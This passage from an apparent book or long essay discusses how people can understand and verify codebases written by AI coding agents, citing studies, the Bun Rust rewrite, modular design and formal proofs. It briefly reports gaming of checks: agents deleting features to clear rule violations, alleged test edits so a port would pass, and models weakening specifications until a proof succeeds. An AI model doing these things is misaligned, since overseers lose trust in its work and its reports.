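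In more than 90% of cases, the merged program still behaved correctly. Most failures were cautious: the agent didn't find the few lines that really differed, so it left too much code unmerged. Agents were much more accurate when the researchers told them there was only one difference. They also did better when variables kept the same names in both classes, which suggests that they rely on names to judge what code does. Claude Opus 4.7 had little trouble with 50-line classes, so the size at which agents fail depends on the model.

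If an agent used a search tool to list every place that calls a function, the list is therefore likely to be reliable. Its claim that two components handle errors in the same way deserves more suspicion, especially if different agents wrote the components and chose different names. The classes compared were short and artificial, however, and comparing classes is only one of the skills needed to describe a system.

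The evidence from real projects is much weaker. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel also analysed agents' work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source projects. Agents were less likely to succeed when they made more calls to read and analyse code (a correlation of −0.200) and when they changed more lines (−0.159). The two measures account for only about 4% and 2.5% of the variation in success, so neither predicts it well, and the difference between them is small. It is also unclear whether more reading contributes to failure, since an agent that is already stuck may keep reading.

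### Whether a map adds understanding or redirects it

People responsible for a system may also learn something different from a map than from talking with an agent. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that displays a project as a graph next to the chat window. A model reads the project's files and infers up to eight modules, which appear as cards joined by labelled arrows. The graph highlights modules while the agent works on them, and users can open a module for more detail.

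Sixteen people with 2 to 10 years of programming experience took part. Half had the graph and half had only the chat. With an agent's help, they made three successive changes to a program that converts plain text into web pages, with 15 minutes for each change. They then answered questions about the features they had built. The two groups earned the same number of points, but for knowing different things.

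| | With the graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | 44 | 44 |
| Points for relationships between components | 37 | 27 |
| Points for exact locations in the code | 7 | 17 |

These totals suggest that the graph redirected people's attention without adding to what they understood overall. That could still be worthwhile for someone responsible for the whole system, because the relationships between components are usually harder to recover than their locations. Chou and colleagues point out that a search can often recover a forgotten location, while working out how several components fit together may require reading many files.

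Some results suggest that the graph also added understanding. On questions about a feature that nobody had changed, the typical graph user scored 2.5 out of 5 and the typical chat user 0.5. Chat users also took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while graph users took 0.4 minutes longer. The graph may have helped people remember the project from one task to the next. But the researchers had not planned to compare the slowdown, and say that another study should test it.

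Each group had eight people, so all of the comprehension results are very uncertain. Graph users had an estimated advantage in understanding relationships, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small disadvantage to a large advantage. Participants could also look at their interface during the test, so graph users may have read some relationships off the screen. A model scored the answers, and no human checked its scores.

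Neither group did well. Each earned about a third of the 128 points available to its eight members, even though every participant's program passed all its tests. Many had pasted the task into the chat, and all eight graph users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The graph could show them where to look, but they didn't always look because the agent could finish the job without them.

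The graph may also be less useful for larger systems. Chou and colleagues tested it on one project, and the tool sends the whole project to the model at once. A limit of eight modules keeps the picture readable, but a system with 400 components would average 50 per module.

### Reasons that the code does not contain

Descriptions recovered from code are weakest at explaining why a system is the way it is. De Luca and colleagues' tool has a section where the model infers the reasons for the design from choices visible in the code. But the tool removes the comments, where programmers may have written down the real reasons, before the model sees the code, so the section can give a plausible justification that nobody on the team ever considered. Sas and colleagues judged their own statements of intent only against what the code supports, because the original intentions could not be recovered.

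Some requirements are also hard to see in the structure of the code. Sas and colleagues' best generator scored 3.8 out of 5 for requirements about what a system does, but only 2.5 for requirements about qualities such as speed and security. A dependency graph can show that a shop contacts a bank, but not how quickly the bank must respond.

A more serious problem arises when the code is wrong, because an accurate description can make a fault look like part of the design. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested OpenWiki, a tool that generates documentation for a repository. In one case, the program's results depended on the order of its inputs or steps when they should not have. OpenWiki accurately described this behaviour, and an agent that relied on the description reproduced it and failed the task. The agent had also failed without documentation.

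A tool can explain the purpose of code better if it has sources other than the code. Wang and colleagues drew the purposes of features from issue reports and commit messages. A documentation tool could use the same material and cite the source of each reason. If an agent wrote the commit message, the stated reason may be wrong, so a team would still want a person to confirm the important ones. If nobody recorded a reason, it is more useful for the tool to write "unknown" than to make a convincing guess.

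### Keeping the description up to date

A description can become false as soon as someone changes the code, and agents change code quickly. *RepoAgent* addressed this early on with an update stage meant to keep the documentation current. Vibe-GUIDE goes further by updating its graph during the session. After each edit, a model receives the new code and the previous graph, with instructions to leave unaffected modules unchanged.

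Stability matters because people have to learn a map before it can help them, and some of that learning is wasted if the modules' names keep changing. Vibe-GUIDE does not save its graph between sessions, so opening the same project again can produce different names and captions. Chou and colleagues have not measured how much the division into modules varies. A team that wants a lasting map could store it with the code and review changes to it as carefully as changes to the program. Reviewers would then also notice when an agent had moved a responsibility from one module to another.

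A less obvious problem with automatic updates is that they can hide mistakes. When an agent changes the code by mistake, the tool rewrites the description to match, removing the mismatch that might have exposed the mistake. Storey's AI check found that one of her changes contradicted an earlier decision only because the record of that decision had stayed the same. A team can therefore let tools rewrite the description of what the system does, but keep a separate list of what it must do and why, which only a responsible person may change. When the description and the list conflict, someone has to decide which is wrong.

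## Structuring the system so that its parts can be understood separately

When every part of a system relies on the details of every other part, a reader has to learn all of those details, even with a good overview. A long-standing solution is to structure the system so that someone working on one part needs to know only the interfaces of the others. A part's interface specifies how other parts may use it and what behavior they can rely on.

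### Near-decomposability

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak, though not negligible. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

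Simon wrote *r*<sub>ij</sub> for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The rate is high if the two are neighbours in one room, low if a room wall separates them, and zero if they share no wall. As a result, each room behaves almost independently over a short period. Over a long period, the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

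Programs that follow the same pattern are easier to understand. Someone changing the example shop's price library may need to know the tax on an order, but not how the tax component calculates it.

Simon also saw that an outline can show the relations among the main parts and those inside each part, but that a detail linking a piece of one part to a piece of another is likely to get lost. He noted that some systems have one part with strong links to most of the others. His example was consumption in an economy. In software, that part is often a shared database. He suspected that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that have no hierarchy of parts.

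A further difficulty with software is that the strength of a link between two components can change, whereas a wall insulates equally well every day. The link between the shop's payment handler and its queue, for example, can be weak for months and then suddenly matter.

### Information hiding

Simon mostly described systems that already existed. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide a new one. His example was a program that produces an index in which readers can look up a line by any of its words. The program repeatedly moves the first word of a line to the end, so "Pride and Prejudice" also yields "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". It then prints every version of every line in alphabetical order.

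Parnas divided this program in two ways. The first follows the steps of the work. One module reads the lines into memory, another builds a table of shifted lines, a third sorts the table, a fourth prints the result, and a master module runs them in order. Parnas expected most programmers to choose something like this. The modules work on the same tables, so everyone who writes a module must know how the tables are laid out.

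For each decision that might change, the other division has a module that hides it from the rest of the system. A line-storage module holds the text, and other modules get characters from it by calling `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. The circular shifter offers a similar function for the shifted lines. Its callers work the same way whether it stores those lines or computes each one on request.

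Parnas then considered five decisions that someone might want to change later.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected when divided by steps | Modules affected when divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Using an index for the shifted lines | Circular shift, alphabetizer, output | Circular shifter |
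| Sorting everything before printing starts | At least alphabetizer and output | Alphabetizer |

The division also affects what people must read. To understand the output module in the first design, a reader has to learn something about the input, shifting and sorting modules, because the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas judged that this was not true of the second design, but called the judgement subjective. He also found that he had mistakenly specified a particular order for the shifted lines in the circular shifter's interface. Callers did not need that order, and specifying it ruled out a version that produced the lines already sorted.

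Both designs could produce identical running programs. Every test of the program's behaviour would then give the same result for both, so an agent that gets feedback only from tests would learn nothing about which structure is easier to change.

### Rules that a program can enforce

An agent adding a feature can cross a boundary between components in seconds, for example by reading another component's data directly because that is quickest. Teams can make boundaries harder to cross in several ways, illustrated here with the invented shop.

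| Measure | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | The payment handler offers one operation, "charge this order", and answers paid, refused or unknown | How long the answer takes |
| Types, which restrict the kind of value that can go in each place | Code that passes a weight as a sum of money fails a check before it runs | Whether the sum is right |
| Forbidden dependency | Only the payment handler may import the bank's library | Whether components affect each other through shared data |
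| Size limit | No file may exceed 500 lines | Whether someone has just cut a tangled file in two |
| Recorded decision | "Keys exist to make repeated requests harmless" | Whether the code still follows the decision |

Forbidding the dependency probably saves the most reading. As long as the code follows this rule, anyone looking for the code that charges customers only has to search one component. A program can enforce the rule by checking every import and blocking the pull request if any are forbidden. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that tools such as ArchUnit run rules of this kind as ordinary tests.

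Some rules need more judgement. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a tool that turns the instruction files developers write for agents into automatic checks. For example, the code editor VS Code has a rule that general-purpose utilities belong in its lowest layer, and a program can detect a utility in the wrong layer. VS Code also has a rule that components should not directly use each other's storage keys. For this rule, ContextCov uses a model to judge whether a change complies, and warns of possible violations.

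A written rule may also misdescribe the code. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 dependency rules from instruction files in 115 open-source projects. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when developers wrote them, and nearly all of these stayed broken. The code that broke a rule was usually older than the rule. One project forbade a library in its business code, which already imported it 107 times. Several of these rules described a migration the team had started but not finished. Such rules can still guide new code, but a reader who trusts them may skip the code that breaks them. A team should run each rule against the code when writing it, and list the exceptions next to it.

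Automatic checks can also help agents repair their mistakes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) compared how well three models of different sizes repaired violations of such rules. When a mid-size model received findings from an external checker and had to pass a check for deleted features, it succeeded in twice as many runs as the largest model working alone, at about a fifth of the cost per run. The deletion check matters because an agent can remove a violation by deleting the feature that contains it.

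### A product written entirely by agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI used such measures on a product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. The figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

The team started with three engineers and an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the team had grown to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the repository held about a million lines. Hundreds of people inside the company had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

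A million lines in five months is 200,000 a month, and reading them once at 300 lines an hour would take about 670 hours a month, more time than three full-time engineers have. The team relied on enforced structure instead. Each business area has the same layers, from data types at one end to the user interface at the other, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Code reaches the services that every area needs, such as login, through a single interface.

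Checking programs, also written by Codex, block any other dependency. They enforce naming conventions, a maximum file size and a standard log format, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix the fault. A file of about 100 lines directs agents to more detailed documents, and plans for complex work include a decision log.

People set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and check the outcomes. They can review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Agents now regularly look for code that breaks the rules and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

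The case suggests that strict boundaries are compatible with very fast growth. It is much weaker evidence about whether people understand the system, because the team optimised the code first for Codex to read. Lopopolo reports neither defect rates nor any test of what the engineers know about the system, and says the team does not yet know how such a design holds up over years. *Harness Engineering*, an outside comment on Martin Fowler's website, argues that controls of this kind should aim to direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily to eliminate it.

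### Whether agents preserve structure over many changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, a search tool for Python files must later handle other languages, which is much easier if the first version kept the language-specific code separate. The specifications leave the internal structure to the agent, which never sees the tests.

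The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which rises by one with each simple branch. Every function has a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

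Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines, and five functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and the small ones have a combined mass of 5 × 4 × √25 = 100. Erosion is 120 / 220, or about 0.55.

The study covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.6. It compared their programs with 473 open-source Python repositories.

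| | Agents' programs | Open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Duplication almost doubled as the problems progressed. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote two nearly identical branches for each of seven options instead of writing a helper function.

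The comparison with people is loose because nobody gave programmers the same tasks, and the sampled steps in a repository's history may involve much more or less work than a stage of the benchmark. Erosion also doesn't measure dependencies between components. In the example above, an agent could reduce erosion to zero by cutting the large function into arbitrary pieces, which would not help a reader.

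When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid typical faults, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the open-source average. However, the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and in most cases code still got worse from stage to stage. The effect of instructions may also depend on the existing code. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two architectures and found that instructions changed the structure of only one.

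Newer models do not consistently produce less erosion. GPT-5.5 produced less than GPT-5.2 Codex (0.49 against 0.73), but Opus 4.7 produced slightly more than Opus 4.5 (0.76 against 0.70).

Real projects show some of the same decline. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source repositories that adopted the coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. After adoption, warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and total complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. An initial gain in output disappeared after two months. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

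Much of the added complexity came from having more code. In a separate analysis that adjusted for codebase size, the increase linked to Cursor was about 9%. The researchers did not know which models developers had used. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent features were new or not yet available, so the results may not apply to current agents.

The evidence about dependencies between components is more reassuring. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) studied 151 Java repositories, 74 of which had adopted agentic tools, most often Claude Code. It counted structural problems such as circular dependencies, in which a chain of dependencies leads back to the component where it started. In the months after adoption, the code grew by 12.8%, but the number of problems hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82). Problems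 per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there were more lines.

Ghimire and Damian also confirmed new violations of written rules in only 14 of 7,480 commits. The rate was higher in agent-assisted commits (0.29%) than in other commits (0.16%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

So far, the decline appears mainly in complicated and repetitive code, and much less in the dependencies between components. This decline matters less to a reader who can rely on a component's interface and skip its contents. But Larsen and Moghaddam followed projects for only six months after adoption, and structural damage may take longer to appear.

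### Interactions that no interface mentions

Import rules cover links visible in the code, but components can affect each other in other ways. Suppose the invented shop's database accepts 100 connections at a time, and sending the newsletter takes up 98 of them. Payments will then stall, although neither component refers to the other. If the newsletter's database password also gives access to payment records, an attacker who breaks into the newsletter can read those records.

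Retries can multiply in the same hidden way. If the checkout page submits an order up to three times, the queue delivers each submission up to three times, and the handler calls the bank up to three times per delivery, one order can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the bank, even though each limit is reasonable in its own component. If the bank is already slow, the extra requests slow it further and cause more retries, which can keep it overloaded after the original problem has gone.

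The sociologist Charles Perrow examined such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He used the term "interactive complexity" to mean that parts of a system can interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand, for instance because one component serves several purposes. He considered it most dangerous in tightly coupled systems, where one event follows another so fast that people have little chance to step in. He argued that small failures in a system with both properties will eventually combine into a serious accident, and that extra safety devices can add to the danger by adding interactions. The shop's retries fit his description of such devices, since their purpose is to make payments more reliable. Perrow offered no precise measure of either property, which makes his claim hard to test.

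The accidents Perrow describes begin when several small things go wrong. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can also happen when no component fails. Every part may meet its specification and the parts may still be unsafe in combination. She concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that making each part more reliable does not guarantee it.

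### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which lost contact with Earth on 3 December 1999 as it arrived at Mars. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause is uncertain. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published the most probable explanation in 2000.

The lander had engines to slow its fall and three folding legs, each with a sensor to detect the ground. When a sensor reported touchdown, the software had to shut down the engines at once so they would not tip the lander over. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly report a touchdown. Engineers knew this from tests, so the system's requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until just before landing, which the final design set at 40 metres.

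Under the requirements, the software also had to start reading the sensors much earlier, to keep the processor load constant. The program read them a hundred times a second and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row showed one. It waited until an altitude of 40 metres to act on that record, but did not clear it first. The requirements did not describe the false signals, so the programmers did not know why the early data was dangerous.

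At 40 metres, the software would have shut down the engines because a touchdown had been recorded when the legs unfolded. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 kilometres an hour. By Leveson's account, nothing had broken. The legs normally produced these false signals, and the software treated them as a touchdown because that is what its programmers understood them to mean.

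A test of the landing sequence could have exposed the fault, but a wiring mistake kept the sensors from reporting anything. Engineers corrected the wiring and repeated the touchdown part of the test, but they did not unfold the legs again.

Leveson's approach is to state the constraints that the whole system must satisfy and then ask what enforces each one. In the invented shop, one such constraint is that the handler must finish before the queue delivers the order again. Once someone has stated it, a line of code can check it on every pull request:

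```python
assert handler.tries * handler.wait < queue.redelivery_limit
```

Three tries of 12 seconds exceed the 30-second limit, so the check fails and blocks the agent's harmless-looking change. However, the check ties together two numbers that used to be private, so neither component can change its own limit freely. It also does not prevent the double charge that can follow a worker's crash.

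## Checking the system's behaviour instead of reading its code

The one-line check on the shop's two time limits protects reviewers even if they haven't read the handler or the queue. A team can check much more of a system without reading its code by comparing it with an older version, proving that it meets a specification, or watching it run. The team then has less code to understand, but still has to understand what it is checking the system against.

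### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript and TypeScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, where programmers must free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026, he had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

The rewrite took 11 days from start to merge, with one engineer supervising. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so his account is not independent.

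The merge added just over a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours to read them, or nearly two years of full-time work. Sumner relied mainly on the old code and Bun's existing test suite. The agents translated the old code file by file and kept its architecture, so anyone unsure what a new file should do could look at the original. The test suite is written in TypeScript, so it does not depend on the language Bun is written in. On Linux, it has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results.

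Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours with the model working out how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. The model turned this into a guide, and agents produced a second file on how long each stored value must stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. None of the translated code worked at first. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days.

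Other agents compared the changes with the originals and looked for faults. Sumner checked that these AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and enforcing the two guides. He also read "a lot of the code" himself, next to the Zig version. He merged the translation after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running.

Because so much depended on the tests, critics asked whether any had been changed. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that some were altered to make the Rust version pass. Sumner's figures show no skipped or deleted tests, but some could still have been edited.

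Editing a test can also be legitimate. One test required Bun to give an error for a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file without an error, so the test failed. In such a case, someone has to decide whether to change the program or the test.

### Faults that appeared after the merge

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions (things that had stopped working), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

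One of them involved a check whose code also did some work. Zig runs the code inside `assert(...)` in every build, while Rust runs the code inside `debug_assert!(...)` in debug builds but leaves it out of the release build that users get. In Bun, that code added a file to a list used for updating web pages during development, so updates failed in some projects even though they worked in the debug build. The two lines look almost identical, so a reviewer comparing them would have needed to know this difference between the languages to notice the problem.

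Another regression occurred because an agent had written a placeholder of 64 for the size of a block of memory, where the original had 2,048. This lowered the maximum number of long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but none of the tests can have, since they all passed. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Comparing a new program with an old one cannot reveal faults that both share. If agents translated the invented shop's payment code into Rust, both versions would charge customers twice for the same orders, so the comparison would not detect the error.

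The Bun team also used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for signs of failure such as crashes. About 100 billion runs of the parts of Bun that read code and data files led to around 15 pull requests with fixes. Fuzzing doesn't need an older version of the program to compare against, but it detects crashes much more easily than wrong answers.

The translation seems to have gone well. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that were fixed in the new one. Prisma, a company that ran the Rust version in production early on, found that it behaved better than the stable release Prisma had been testing. Prisma also wrote that the translated code still needed review, and that people should rework the clumsier parts in pieces small enough to reason about. The stable release of the Rust version came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun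 1.4*), so three months of further work followed the 11 days.

### The knowledge behind the comparison

Sumner had written the first version of Bun and knew its design. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that repeating the result requires an engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust test suite. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust. The translation is therefore a good way to preserve a theory of the program, in Naur's sense, but a team that no longer understood its old program wouldn't understand a faithful copy of it either.

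The old code becomes less useful for comparison as the new code diverges from it, and new features have no old version to compare against. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted 15,800 commits by the project's automated account in one month and 790 by Sumner. Piirainen is a disappointed user, and commit counts do not show how much code changed or who checked it. Still, at that pace, a comparison with the Zig version will soon cover only part of Bun.

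Where a working original exists, a team can go beyond a fixed set of tests, because the original gives the expected result for any input. In October 2026, the Bun team released a program that finds type errors in TypeScript code, translated from one of Microsoft's. It passed all 51,210 checks in the official test suite, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, considered this insufficient for such a complex program. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects, for example by leaving out packages they needed, and ran both programs on them. Each error had to match in its file, line, column and error code. Someone still had to realise that badly configured projects were worth testing.

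### Combining proofs about components

Any set of tests covers only some of the possible inputs. Formal verification aims to cover all of them with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which another program then checks. A large system is too complicated to prove in one piece, so engineers prove statements about its components and combine them. A common way to do this is the assume-guarantee rule:

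If M<sub>1</sub> satisfies P whenever A holds, and M<sub>2</sub> ensures A, then M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> together satisfy P.

In the invented shop, P is the invariant that each order leads to at most one charge. M<sub>1</sub> is the payment handler and the bank combined, and A is the assumption that all requests for an order carry the same key. The first condition of the rule is true because the bank treats all requests with the same key as a single request.

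M<sub>2</sub> is then the queue together with the key generator. These two do not ensure A, because a second delivery comes with a new key, so the rule does not establish P. A failed proof alone doesn't show that P is false, since a different argument might succeed.

One such argument depends on the queue delivering each order only once. The worker uses one key per delivery, so this would also guarantee at most one charge per order. The queue delivers an order once if the worker confirms it within 30 seconds, and a healthy worker always did so before the wait rose from 8 seconds to 12.

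The table shows when each assumption holds. The last column keeps the 12-second wait but uses the better repair, in which the key comes from the order number.

| Assumption | 8-second wait | 12-second wait | Key from the order number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queue delivers each order once | Unless a worker crashes | Unless a worker crashes or the bank is slow | Unless a worker crashes or the bank is slow |
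| All requests for an order carry the same key | Unless a worker crashes | Unless a worker crashes or the bank is slow | Always |

Either assumption is enough to prove P, so the repair works because it makes the second one true in all circumstances.

The argument for the 8-second wait depends on both components, since the handler relies on the queue to deliver once and the queue relies on the handler to finish in time. The argument is sound because the handler's maximum running time does not depend on the queue. If each component's guarantee depended on the other's, both guarantees could hold even if neither component did its job, just as two people who each agree to pay once the other has paid can both keep the agreement without paying.

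Someone using the rule can ignore most of the code inside each component. But they need a theory of the whole system to find an assumption that is strong enough to prove the invariant and that the other components can ensure.

### The cost of a proof

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its C code met its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly two person-years to design and write. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, around 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest largely on reusable tools and methods.

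That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code. If total effort grew only in proportion to the code, a million-line system would take about 2,300 person-years. Few organisations could consider such a proof for anything but a small, critical component.

Models could change how much work it takes to prove code correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that a checking program would accept. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications for three sets of tools.

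| Language or tool | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The success rate on pure Dafny verification, a simpler task, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, so these figures from 2025 probably understate what current models can do. The checking program also rejects faulty proofs, so a failed attempt wastes time and computing power but does not mislead anyone the way a false explanation can.

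Other results were much lower. In *From Informal to Formal* (2025), ten models without special training produced complete formal proofs in 7.70% of cases. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) had models write the code, the specification and the proof together, and they generally did poorly.

The programs in this research can also be very small. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that some earlier Dafny benchmarks consist of textbook tasks averaging 19 lines, and offers harder algorithmic problems. A model that can prove a sorting routine correct may still fail to find the right assumptions for the shop's three components, because the difficulty there lies in how the components interact.

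Some researchers also try to combine statements about components without formal proof. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) has a model describe parts of a program in ordinary language, then use those descriptions to look for memory errors in the whole program. In preliminary results on one set of tests, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 153 to 96, and the model still missed no faults. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, false alarms rose from 63 to 137, though missed faults fell from 44 to 31. No separate program checks the descriptions, and the paper warns that if one omits a condition or claims too much, combining it with others can amplify the error.

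### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that the code meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what anyone wanted. For example, a shop that never charges anyone satisfies a rule that allows at most one charge per order. The specification must also require that every accepted order is eventually paid for or sent to a clerk. Even then, a shop could meet both requirements while charging every customer the wrong amount. Each added requirement rules out another kind of failure, but someone has to think of the requirement first.

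This matters more when the model that writes the code also writes the specification. It can repeat the same misreading of the task in both, just as the agent's test repeated its mistake about the delivery charge. The model could also weaken a requirement until the proof succeeds. *VerifyThisBench* tried to measure whether the specifications fitted the tasks by asking the models themselves, but acknowledges that their answers may be unreliable.

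Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the code. Klein and colleagues, for example, assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. In the shop, even a key made from the order number protects customers only as long as the bank stores it. Suppose the bank deletes keys after 24 hours. A payment goes through on Friday, but the bank's reply gets lost and the order goes to a clerk. On Monday, the clerk submits it again with the same key, and the bank charges the customer a second time. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false. The person responsible would have to read the list of assumptions and know enough about banks to question that one.

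A specification can also be too long to read. The main specification of seL4's behaviour had about 4,900 lines. At 300 lines an hour, which is optimistic for formal logic, reading it would take 16 hours, compared with 29 for the C code. Researchers later used the specification to prove shorter statements about security, for example that a program cannot change data without permission. Someone responsible for the system can learn a lot from such a statement and its assumptions without reading the whole specification.

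Proving a few important invariants is probably more realistic for an ordinary company than verifying a whole system. The shop could specify the at-most-once rule on a page, have an agent attempt the proof, and spend its reading time on that page and the proof's assumptions.

### Traces of a running system

Assumptions about banks, networks and customers are often easier to check while the system is running. Many teams record traces, which show a single request's path through the components and how long each step took. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* explains that a trace shows how code behaves under real load, whereas reviewers see how it is built.

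In a New Relic survey described in the article, technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own people's code at review. They also reported nearly twice as many critical problems in operation with AI-generated code as with peer-reviewed human code. New Relic sells monitoring software, and the survey recorded leaders' impressions rather than measured failure rates. Still, the contrast is plausible, because a reviewer can see clean structure more easily than what happens when a bank is slow to respond.

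A trace of the double charge would contain all the relevant facts: two deliveries, two keys and two completed payments. But people might not look at it, because both workers report success and an error display would show zero. An automatic alarm would have to count the completed charges for each order and report any total above one. Whoever sets it up needs to know the invariant, that each order is charged at most once, but not how the handler, queue or key generator works. The alarm would catch double charges from causes nobody had thought of, including a bank losing its record of the keys, but only after the customer had paid twice.

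### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the shop processes 10,000 orders with a new version and no customer pays twice. If each order has the same probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the probability of *n* orders without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get an upper limit for *p* at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

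Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 orders without a failure, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A shop with a million orders a day could therefore have that record and still double-charge up to 300 customers a day. To bring the limit down to one customer a day, it would need three million orders in a row without a failure.

Even this is too optimistic if failures come in clusters. The double charge depends on the bank being slow, so 10,000 orders on one good afternoon provide little more evidence than a single order. Counting afternoons would be better. After 30 afternoons without a double charge, the rule gives a limit of 3/30, so the bank could still be slow enough to cause one on up to 10% of afternoons, or about three a month.

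Many companies limit the harm from undiscovered faults through staged release. They give a new version to a small share of users, compare its results with those of the old version, and increase the share if nothing looks wrong. This works well for frequent faults, but rare ones usually get through. If a fault affects one order in 100,000, a shop that sends 1% of its million daily orders to the new version has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure on the first day. At full release, the same fault would affect about ten orders a day.

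Staged release can also miss faults that depend on how many copies of the new version are running. When 1% of the worker processes retry requests to the bank too often, the extra requests may have little effect on the bank's system, but when all of them do, they may overload it. Restoring the old version also does not bring back records that the new one has deleted.

### Causing failures on purpose

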